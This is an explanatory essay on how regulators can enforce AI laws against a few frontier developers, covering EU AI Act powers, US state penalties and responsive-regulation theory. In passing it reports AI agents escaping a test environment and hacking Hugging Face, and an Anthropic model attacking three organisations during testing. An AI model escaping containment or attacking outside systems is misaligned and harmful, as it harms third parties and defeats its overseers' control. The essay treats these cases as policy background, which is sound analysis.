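# How regulators should enforce rules against a few powerful AI developers: warnings, penalties and proof of intent

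## The choices a regulator has when a company breaks a rule

Regulatory enforcement is how a public authority makes companies follow the rules. The authority may be a specialist agency, a government department or, in the United States, a state's attorney general. When it finds a breach, it can usually choose whether to talk to the company, warn it, order it to change something, seek a fine, stop part of its business or bring a criminal case. The harsher responses tend to need more evidence, and some need evidence of what people inside the company knew or intended.

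Regulators of factories, banks and airlines have long had to choose how to respond when a company breaks a rule. In 2026 that choice became pressing for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (statutes define them by computing power and sometimes by revenue). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against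 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, whose model had attacked three organisations during testing.

### The steps, in order of severity

Britain's workplace safety regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and its inspectors must follow a published policy. HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) runs from verbal advice up to prosecution but has no civil penalties in it. For those, a better model is Australia's *Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014*, a set of standard powers that other Australian statutes can switch on. Details differ from statute to statute, but the usual pattern is this:

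| Step | Who decides | What the regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An official | Nothing |
| Conciliation | An official and the company, by agreement | Nothing |
| Warning | An official | An opinion that a breach exists or is close |
| Binding order | An official, with appeal to a tribunal | An opinion that a breach exists and needs a remedy |
| Civil penalty | A court or the regulator itself | The breach, on the balance of probabilities |
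| Restriction on business | Usually the regulator | A serious risk, sometimes without any breach |
| Prosecution | A prosecutor brings the case, a court decides it | Every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Loss of licence | Usually the licensing authority, with appeal | Usually a serious breach or unfitness, to the civil standard |

Advice and conciliation need no proof because they take nothing away from the company. Conciliation means seeking compliance through discussion and agreement, without a formal finding of breach. The lack of a finding is also a weakness, because the regulator has no earlier breach on record to cite if the company breaks the rule again a year later.

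A warning is a notice that the regulator considers a rule broken or at risk, with no sanction attached yet. It has little immediate effect on the company, but anyone who has read it will struggle to claim they didn't know about the problem. That may matter a good deal if a later case depends on what the company knew. England and Wales also have a stronger version, the simple caution. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) *Approving cautions* describes it as an inspector's statement, accepted by the company in writing, that the company has committed an offence. HSE can use it only where it could properly have prosecuted.

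A binding order tells the company what to fix and by when. HSE calls its version an improvement notice, and ignoring one is a crime. According to HSE's *Types of notice*, the notice should not require more than the law does, and an appeal suspends it until the tribunal hears the case or the company withdraws the appeal. A company that releases a new product every few months may benefit from the suspension almost as much as from winning the appeal.

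A civil penalty is a fine without a criminal conviction; EU law calls its version an administrative fine. In Australia, the regulator applies to a court, which follows the civil rules of evidence, and the maximum for a company is five times the figure in the statute. If a company misses a deadline set by a rule, each day it is late is a separate breach. An officer who has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach occurred can also issue an infringement notice, which names a sum the company can pay instead of going to court. Some regulators can impose penalties without going to court, such as the registrar described in *Section 14*, an official note on a British statute, who will probably do so for lesser failings such as administrative oversight.

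The balance of probabilities means "more probable than not", which is a much lower standard than the criminal one. A regulator using it may still have to prove fault. For example, *MLR1PP5300*, a British government manual on penalties, requires the regulator to show that the company more probably than not failed carelessly or deliberately.

Restrictions on business can hurt a company more than a fine, yet they need less proof. HSE can serve a prohibition notice when an inspector believes that an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury, even if nobody has broken the law, and the notice can take effect at once. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has also had the power to restrict access to AI models since August 2026. How much a regulator must prove depends on whether the measure is meant to punish, not on how much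 the company loses. A two-month halt to a product could cost a developer far more than a criminal fine, but because its purpose is to prevent harm, an official's reasoned opinion may be enough to justify it.

Prosecution is a criminal case against a company or a person. HSE decides whether to prosecute in England and Wales, but in Scotland the public prosecutor decides. HSE needs a realistic prospect of conviction and must also think the case is in the public interest. When it weighs the public interest, it can consider the accused's state of mind even if the offence does not require proof of it. HSE expects that it will normally prosecute where it finds reckless disregard of safety requirements, or where someone wilfully supplied false information about a significant risk. A civil penalty does not always rule out a later prosecution. Under the Australian Act, a prosecution can follow a civil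 penalty for the same conduct, but a civil penalty cannot follow a conviction.

A regulator can take away a licence only where the law requires one. Peter Wills proposes such a law for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research centre GovAI. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then revoke the developer's licence in extreme cases.

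Regulators often leave their more severe options unused. For *Of Manners Gentle*, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) interviewed senior officials at 96 Australian business regulators. All but one of the agencies could prosecute, directly or through a minister, but a third had not done so in the previous three years.

A sanction can also change behaviour through fear of future sanctions, which is called deterrence. Specific deterrence affects the company that the regulator punished, and general deterrence affects other companies that see the punishment. HSE treats general deterrence as a reason to consider prosecution, and it considers publicising convictions that might deter others.

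### What the company knew or intended

In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. "Knowingly" refers to a state of mind, one of several that the law distinguishes. Suppose a rule requires a warehouse to keep its fire exit unlocked during working hours, and an inspector finds it padlocked.

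Under strict liability the company is liable for the breach whatever it knew or intended, so the regulator only has to prove that the door was padlocked. According to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the country's criminal code, a reasonable mistake of fact is still a defence to a strict liability offence. A manager who tried the door that morning, found it open and had no reason to expect a change might have that defence.

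Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken. To prove it, the inspector has to show how the warehouse was usually run, for example that nobody had checked the door for weeks when a well-run warehouse checks daily. Criminal negligence requires a more serious lapse. Under Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995*, the lapse must be so great, and the risk so high, that the conduct merits criminal punishment.

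Knowledge is awareness of the relevant facts, as when the manager saw the padlock and walked on. Intent is acting in order to bring about a result, such as fitting the padlock so that nobody could leave before the end of the shift. Lawyers distinguish the two because a manager who knew the exit was blocked may not have wanted it blocked. The distinction is somewhat less clear in the Australian code, which also treats people as intending a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The code also recognises recklessness, which means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. A manager who has heard that the night guard sometimes locks the door, and does not check, is probably reckless.

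Most criminal offences require proof of one of these mental states beyond reasonable doubt, as Mondaq's *What are the mental elements for Criminal Code Act 1995 offences* explains. A civil penalty under the Australian Act normally requires none of them, unless the rule provides otherwise. A company has no mind of its own, so any rule that depends on knowledge needs rules of attribution to determine whose knowledge counts as the company's.

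### Why frontier developers are unusual

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier AI developers in the United States at five to ten. With so few, a regulator can get to know each company, and each company will study what happens to the others. But negligence is also harder to judge, because there is little ordinary practice to show what a reasonable company would have done, and the companies under scrutiny are setting that practice themselves.

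These companies can also presumably afford to contest any order to the last appeal. California attracted $366 billion of AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August count in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Venture capital isn't a legal budget, but it shows how much money they can raise. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI was already defending lawsuits from at least eight states over its chatbot when California sued.

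AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to policymakers on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. Later events fit that assumption. In October 2026, some three months after the Hugging Face hack came to light, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models' breaches had affected any organisation in the EU, according to Bloomberg's sources. California went further and demanded information by subpoena. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena about six weeks before the state sued (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

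Finally, governments want these companies to succeed. Ordinary regulators face a mild form of this pressure (HSE must have regard to economic growth when it enforces), but with AI the pressure also comes from heads of government. President Trump has made American dominance in AI a hallmark of his policy and has accused the EU of aiming its technology laws at US firms, so a fine from Brussels could become a trade dispute. According to budget projections cited by the Los Angeles Times, AI investment helped turn California's deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, but the state still sued. A government's stake in a company's success does not rule out enforcement, though it may well affect which step a regulator chooses.

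### The missed test

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which tests they will run on a new model and what they will do about the results. Suppose the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, and one developer's framework promises to test every model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer then releases a model without running the test.

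In one version, the company skipped the test by mistake. The team that ran it had moved to another department, the test was left off the release checklist, and nobody noticed. In the second, a manager who knew of the promise released the model anyway because the test would have delayed the launch by two weeks. In the third, the manager also had the model's published documentation altered to say that the test took place, and repeated the claim when the regulator asked.

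Under strict liability all of these are breaches, and the regulator can prove them by showing that no test took place. If the person who approved the release had read a log that wrongly listed the test as complete, the developer might plead reasonable mistake. The oversight is probably negligent as well, because a reasonable company does not let a safety test depend on one team's memory. Only the manager's decision involves knowledge. It also involves intent to skip the test, though not to harm anyone. Concealment adds an intent to deceive, which under HSE's policy would normally lead to prosecution if the risk was significant.

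From outside, the oversight and the deliberate decision look the same, and successful concealment looks like compliance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a similar, real complaint. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers. An outsider can see whether a document is missing, but the reason, if anyone wrote it down, is in the company's own records.

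Regulators and scholars disagree about where to start with a developer that skips a required test. Under responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates if the company does not cooperate. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the best-known version, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 "enforcement pyramid". Supporters of deterrence would impose heavy penalties early, reasoning that a company that profits from skipping tests will continue until the penalties exceed the savings. Advocates of supervision, including Wills, would give officials wide discretion and wide access to information to watch a few named companies continuously, so that the officials might notice a missing test before the model is released.

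## What AI laws let regulators do, and what they have done so far

A regulator can follow these strategies only if the law gives it the power to. The European Commission probably has the widest powers over frontier developers, which it uses through its AI Office to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. Some US states can seek civil penalties under their own laws, but the maximum penalties are much smaller than the EU's. The US federal government has so far relied on an investigation and a voluntary agreement.

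### Talks before formal powers

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or people losing control of a model.

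These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The extra time probably helps frontier developers very little, since they replace their leading models every few months.

During that first year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. In an official answer about its new powers, the European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use formal powers where talks are not sufficient. The Act also provides for a more formal kind of conciliation, the "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may hold before the Commission asks for information, access to a model or changes. The AI Office does not have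 to hold one, so a developer cannot delay a formal step by insisting on talks.

Holding talks with a developer also does not prevent the Commission from fining it later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules adopted in July, gives it five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or from the day a continuing breach ends. An invitation to a structured dialogue or a request for information restarts that period. The outer limit is normally ten years, so a developer gains little by prolonging the talks.

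### Requests for information and model evaluations

The first formal step is a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company for the documentation the Act requires, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

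For the missed test, officials could ask for the test results. If there were none, they could ask for the release checklist and the messages in which staff approved the launch, which might show whether the test was missed by mistake or on purpose. But they would depend on the company to find and hand over the right records, because none of the powers over models lets officials search an office or question employees.

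The AI Office can do both when it investigates certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, including those a developer builds on its own model. A developer's chatbot would probably count, so officials might be able to enter the building to investigate the chatbot even though they could not enter it to investigate the underlying model.

If the company's answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. For this kind of evaluation, it does not have to show that an information request has failed.

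The July rules let the Commission ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The Commission can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and to everything the provider's employees can reach. It can require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a developer that saw the regulator's tests might adjust the model to pass them.

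Regulators need people with the expertise to use their access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best candidates, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

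### Ordering changes and blocking a model

After an evaluation, or sometimes without one, the Commission can tell a provider to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request" for this, which sounds optional, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine. The Commission can request:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
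- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most advanced models. If the missed test was one of those duties, then on a plain reading the Commission could not simply order the company to comply. It could require safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern. Yet it could ask the company to withdraw the model without an evaluation, as long as withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the most drastic measure has the fewest written conditions, although a court would presumably expect strong reasons for it.

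A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If these would address the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Unlike ordinary conciliation, this produces a formal decision, though still no finding of breach. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments.

Because all this could take months and a model can do damage in days, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on putting a model on the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence points at first sight to a breach (a "prima facie finding of infringement").

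A developer that received such an order would probably challenge it. The Commission made the July rules under two provisions of the Act, which tell it to set out the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may lead to fines. The developer could argue that a power to block a release is more than a detail of either. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the new rule only determines when it can do so.

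### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher of the two once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules on models, ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer to one, refusing a requested measure, or denying access to a model. In each case it must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", and the maximum fine is the same for all four. A company that conceals a missed test by giving the Commission a false answer therefore faces the same maximum for the false answer as for the missed test, and perhaps a fine for each.

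Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can then see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they may not pass on what they read. This restriction matters more than it would in a larger industry because, with so few developers, some of the evidence may well come from a direct competitor.

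The company can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Because the fine could go up, an appeal carries some risk even for a company that can easily pay its lawyers.

When the Commission sets a fine, it considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also take into account the company's commitments, including those in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

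### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August.

The earlier date is more likely to be right, because a firm that represents providers has probably seen the letters. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes the post. The Commission gave the press further details on 1 September.

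The Commission sent two sets of requests. The first went to providers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work. The second set covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal compliance talks. The AI Office prefers such talks, and was turning to its formal powers because these companies had not joined them.

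Mondaq's figure of more than 30 companies in the copyright group is probably the total for both groups. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies in total. Virkkunen later gave figures of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright.

It is less clear whether the companies had to answer, because the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. The AI Act also allows simple requests, but according to Mondaq, they belong to a separate power over AI systems, in Article 75, and the August letters went to providers of models.

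Requests for information to model providers were binding, whatever their title. Article 91 says that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that such requests would "become mandatory" in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A company that ignored a request might point out that Article 91 only requires the letter to mention fines for bad answers, not for silence, but that argument looks weak given the explicit duty to supply the information and the fine for failing to comply.

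The Commission did not name the recipients at first. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, argued that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems feasible with about ten companies on the safety list, but each company can probably assign more people to writing its reply than the office can assign to reading it.

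The office can rely on others to report some breaches. It has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and the Act gives those companies a right to complain. An employee who knew why a test was not run could tell the Commission what to ask for.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover frontier developers, while Texas's TRAIGA covers AI systems more generally. The California, New York and Texas laws differ most on whether they give a company a right to cure, which is a chance to correct a breach before facing a penalty.

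| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum civil penalty | Right to cure | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Texas TRAIGA | Attorney general | $12,000 for a curable violation, $200,000 for an incurable one, $40,000 a day for a continuing one | 60 days from written notice | 1 January 2026 |

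California's penalties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, making a false statement about their risks or not following their own safety framework. The missed test is a failure to follow the framework, so the developer could owe up to $1 million.

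A developer may owe more if a court finds several violations. If a developer skipped a required test and then published a document saying the test took place, it has arguably broken two rules. One that skipped the same test on four models might owe $4 million in total, which is still a small sum for a company of this size and far below the European maximum.

New York's legislature originally passed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with the governor cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Because the maximum is still higher for repeat violations, a company that expects New York to bring another case against it has a reason to fight even a small first case.

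In Texas, the attorney general must warn a company in writing before suing. If the company corrects the violation within 60 days, and confirms in writing that it has done so and has changed its internal policies, the attorney general cannot sue over it. This works well for a missing notice, which a company can add quickly, but less well when the harm happens before the warning arrives. A company that breaks its written promise faces the lower range of penalties, up to $12,000 per violation. Most of the Texas bans also apply only where the company intended a harmful use, which narrows the law much further.

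### Federal action in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September 2026. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack, so the hack cannot have prompted it.

An FTC investigation does not establish a breach. The agency's general authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot seek a civil penalty for a first breach. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order. If the investigation rests on this authority, its most likely result is a set of binding promises from the company.

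On 29 September, the day before that confirmation, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord itself would impose no penalty, but a company's public claims about it might lead to one. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could probably use the same reasoning against a company that told its customers an outside auditor checked its safety controls when no auditor did.

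Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have introduced a bill that would go further and set penalties by the day. A daily penalty puts pressure on a company to end a continuing breach, such as failing to publish a safety report, because the amount grows until the company acts. It adds little for a single false statement. The EU has no clear equivalent for model providers. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set an amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

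### Penalties so far

As far as public reporting shows, by early December 2026 no regulator had fined a frontier developer under an AI-specific law, reached a settlement with one under such a law, or brought a criminal charge. In September, a European Commission spokesman told journalists it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The remark had no legal force, but it was the nearest thing to a public warning from Brussels.

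The Commission's procedure makes a European fine against OpenAI or Anthropic very unlikely before 2027. According to Bloomberg, the Commission was still planning in December to open formal proceedings against them. Before it can fine them, it must then write preliminary findings, give the companies at least three weeks to reply and consider their replies. Touzet had predicted that the first three to six months of enforcement would "set the tone for years". Four months in, the Commission had asked many questions and punished nobody, which is roughly consistent with its stated preference for dialogue.

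The most prominent case in the United States was California's suit against OpenAI, which was only a few weeks old. If the state wins the profits it is claiming, OpenAI could have to pay more than it would under SB 53's penalties.

Large AI companies have faced harsher treatment under older laws. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission had also begun investigating X in January, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform in connection with its AI tool Grok. It used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, because its powers over AI models would not take effect for another seven months.

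## The case for starting with persuasion and escalating

The European Commission prefers to talk to AI developers before it uses its formal powers, and most regulators have long worked in a similar way. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) observed that most regulators believed in persuasion, while most scholars of regulation thought companies obeyed the law only when they faced tough sanctions. Many of the scholars suspected that regulators had grown too close to the companies, and the regulators tended to think that the scholars didn't know how to get results.

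### Why regulators hold back from punishing

Two books from the 1980s set out the case for conciliation. Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors for *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), and Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan criticised over-strict American regulation in *Going by the Book* (1982). They argued that regulators depend on companies for information, that most breaches come from error, and that people who are trying to comply will resist if the regulator punishes them.

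For AI, the most important argument for starting with persuasion is probably that it gets the regulator more information. An inspector sees a workplace for a few hours, while the staff are there every day. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones got tips. In coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite often saw a manager take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and ask the inspector to insist on it. A safety researcher who has lost an argument about delaying a launch to run a test might do the same, if she expects the regulator to require the test and not to prosecute her team. But such tips are only useful if head office fears the inspector, so a regulator that never punished anyone would get fewer of them.

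There is some evidence that error is common even among large companies. Braithwaite (1993), in *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, a paper for the OECD, cites a review of tax audits of Australia's 100 largest companies. The main cause of non-compliance was disagreement about what the law meant, and the audits had led to only one prosecution for evasion. But according to the same review, the companies had strong reasons to minimise their tax and did so most successfully where the law was unclear. A frontier developer could similarly exploit a vague safety rule.

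Bardach and Kagan described how companies resist punitive regulators by teaching each other methods of legal counterattack. Companies look for loopholes, regulators write more detailed rules to close them, and the rules stop making sense as a whole. AI law may be especially vulnerable to such resistance. California can penalise a large developer for not following its own safety framework, so if the state punished every honest mistake, developers might promise fewer tests in their frameworks.

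New South Wales has tried both persuasion and prosecution in its mining industry. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) compares the state's mines inspectorate before and after 1996, when four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into flooded old workings and drowned. In the seven years before the disaster, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and there were no prosecutions. Afterwards, under political pressure, the government set up an investigations unit made up mainly of former police officers. By August 2008 the state had won 33 prosecutions under an enforcement policy introduced in 1999, some against managers who had been no more than negligent.

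Gunningham and Sinclair drew on 151 interviews at mine sites and others with executives, inspectors and union officials. Managers and inspectors agreed that mines had become much less willing to share information. One inspector said that, 10–20% of the time, managers refused to talk without a lawyer. A mining company complained that the lessons of a fatal accident now took more than two years to come out, because nobody would discuss the causes during a prosecution. Inspectors had also stopped giving advice because they feared that a company would use it as a defence in court.

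Mine managers have an obvious interest in saying that prosecuting them is bad for safety, and Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics on whether it is. The old approach had also failed badly. At one asbestos mine, inspectors routinely warned managers before visiting, which gave them time to hide the worst breaches. Gunningham and Sinclair want prosecution only where someone fell well short of reasonable expectations, was reckless or intended the breach. A minority of inspectors already worked roughly this way, starting with advice and getting tough if it failed, and they kept people's trust at the mines they inspected.

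Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* adds two practical reasons to start with persuasion. Punishment takes a lot of resources, so a highly punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines". Regulators also have to rely more on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for the written rules to keep up. Both reasons apply to the AI Office, whose small staff could spend much of their time on one contested fine.

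### The Federal Aviation Administration's compliance programme

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, formally adopted this approach in its *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Philosophy* (2015). The policy took effect on 26 June that year and covers every FAA office with regulatory responsibilities. According to *FAA compliance action*, by the pilots' association AOPA, staff should try education, counselling and correction first when they can fix a problem without enforcement action.

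The FAA justified the change in a notice to staff, *N 8900.343*, on the grounds that aviation is safe because of the culture and behaviour of the people in it, and that this culture relies on a high degree of voluntary compliance. Aviation Business Journal (2016) also links the change to safety management systems, under which companies look for and deal with hazards in their own operations. Such a system works badly if every hazard a company records can become evidence against it.

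The FAA's mildest response is a "compliance action", such as counselling, extra training or an on-the-spot correction. *FAA Compliance Program (Philosophy)*, a summary of the programme, quotes the agency's list of problems that suit this response: "flawed systems and procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding, or diminished skills". The company or pilot must be willing and able to fix the problem. A compliance action is not a finding of violation. More serious cases lead to administrative action or legal enforcement, the other two responses in the FAA's enforcement order.

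The programme excludes several kinds of breach from this lenient treatment. Under the version now in use, FAA's *Order 8000.373C* (2022), the responses are roughly these:

| What the FAA finds | Response |
|---|---|
| An unintentional breach that the company is willing and able to fix | Correction without penalty |
| Repeated breaches | Possible enforcement |
| Refusal or failure to fix a breach | Legal enforcement |
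| An intentional or reckless breach | Legal enforcement |
| A breach that poses an unacceptable safety risk for any other reason | Legal enforcement |
| A breach for which the law requires enforcement | Legal enforcement |

Suppose an airline's maintenance manual gives an out-of-date setting for a bolt, and a mechanic follows it. The airline would correct the manual, check the affected aircraft and retrain its staff, and would probably pay no penalty. If a manager had known about the error and left it because the checks would ground aircraft, the breach would be intentional or at least reckless, and the FAA would take legal action. It could also take legal action over an honest mistake if the risk was unacceptable.

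The FAA still regularly suspends certificates and imposes civil penalties, according to Aviation Week's *Point Of Law*, which also notes that the 2022 order is guidance without the force of law. The FAA could presumably withdraw it without new legislation. The agency can also risk being lenient because an airline cannot fly without its certificate. A frontier developer needs no equivalent permission to train or release a model, so a regulator that copied the FAA's leniency would not automatically have the same power over developers.

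### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a more general method, in which the regulator's next step depends mainly on how the company responded to the last one. They drew it as a pyramid with persuasion at the base. In their example, the regulator starts there and moves up through a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution and suspension of the company's licence, with permanent loss of the licence at the top. The regulator keeps moving up while the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the company reforms. The pyramid narrows because most cases should end near the base.

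Starting with persuasion makes sense because the regulator rarely knows what kind of company it is dealing with. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who concluded from his work on American price controls in the Second World War that 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impression, not survey results. If they are roughly right, a regulator that treats every company as a cheat insults the large majority, but if it trusts every company, most will stop obeying once they see cheats go unpunished.

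Companies can also fail to comply because they don't know how. In his chapter of Drahos's *Regulatory Theory* (2017), Braithwaite gives the example of a nuclear plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. Neither persuasion nor a fine will help, because he already wants to comply. The regulator has to get him replaced or, if the rest of the management is no better, close the plant. A developer whose engineers don't know how to contain an AI agent is in a similar position.

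Ayres and Braithwaite think a regulator needs many sanctions, because a single drastic one is hard to use. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, everyone knows it won't do so over a minor breach, and the station can ignore the regulator. A regulator with sanctions of varying severity can choose one that the public will accept for the breach. Escalation also discourages delay. Even when compliance costs little, a company may find it cheaper to negotiate for a year than to comply now, unless the penalty rises while it negotiates.

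Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a more severe top sanction should make companies more cooperative at the persuasion stage, since they have more to fear if talks fail. Braithwaite presented this as a hypothesis that still needed fieldwork, and it is harder to judge because some agencies have great powers that they never use. The pollution inspectors Hawkins studied had some success with bluffing. The fines for pollution were tiny, so the inspectors talked up the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that bluffing would work for long in a country as litigious as the United States, and it would probably not work at all on a frontier AI developer, whose lawyers can look up the maximum fine.

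A second pyramid applies to the whole industry. It starts with self-regulation and moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules, the government approves them and the regulator can punish breaches. The next two levels are government rules, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment. California's law on safety frameworks resembles enforced self-regulation, except that the state does not approve a framework before the developer adopts it. If developers wrote frameworks with no real commitments, the next step up would be for the state to write the tests itself.

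### Why forgiveness can pay

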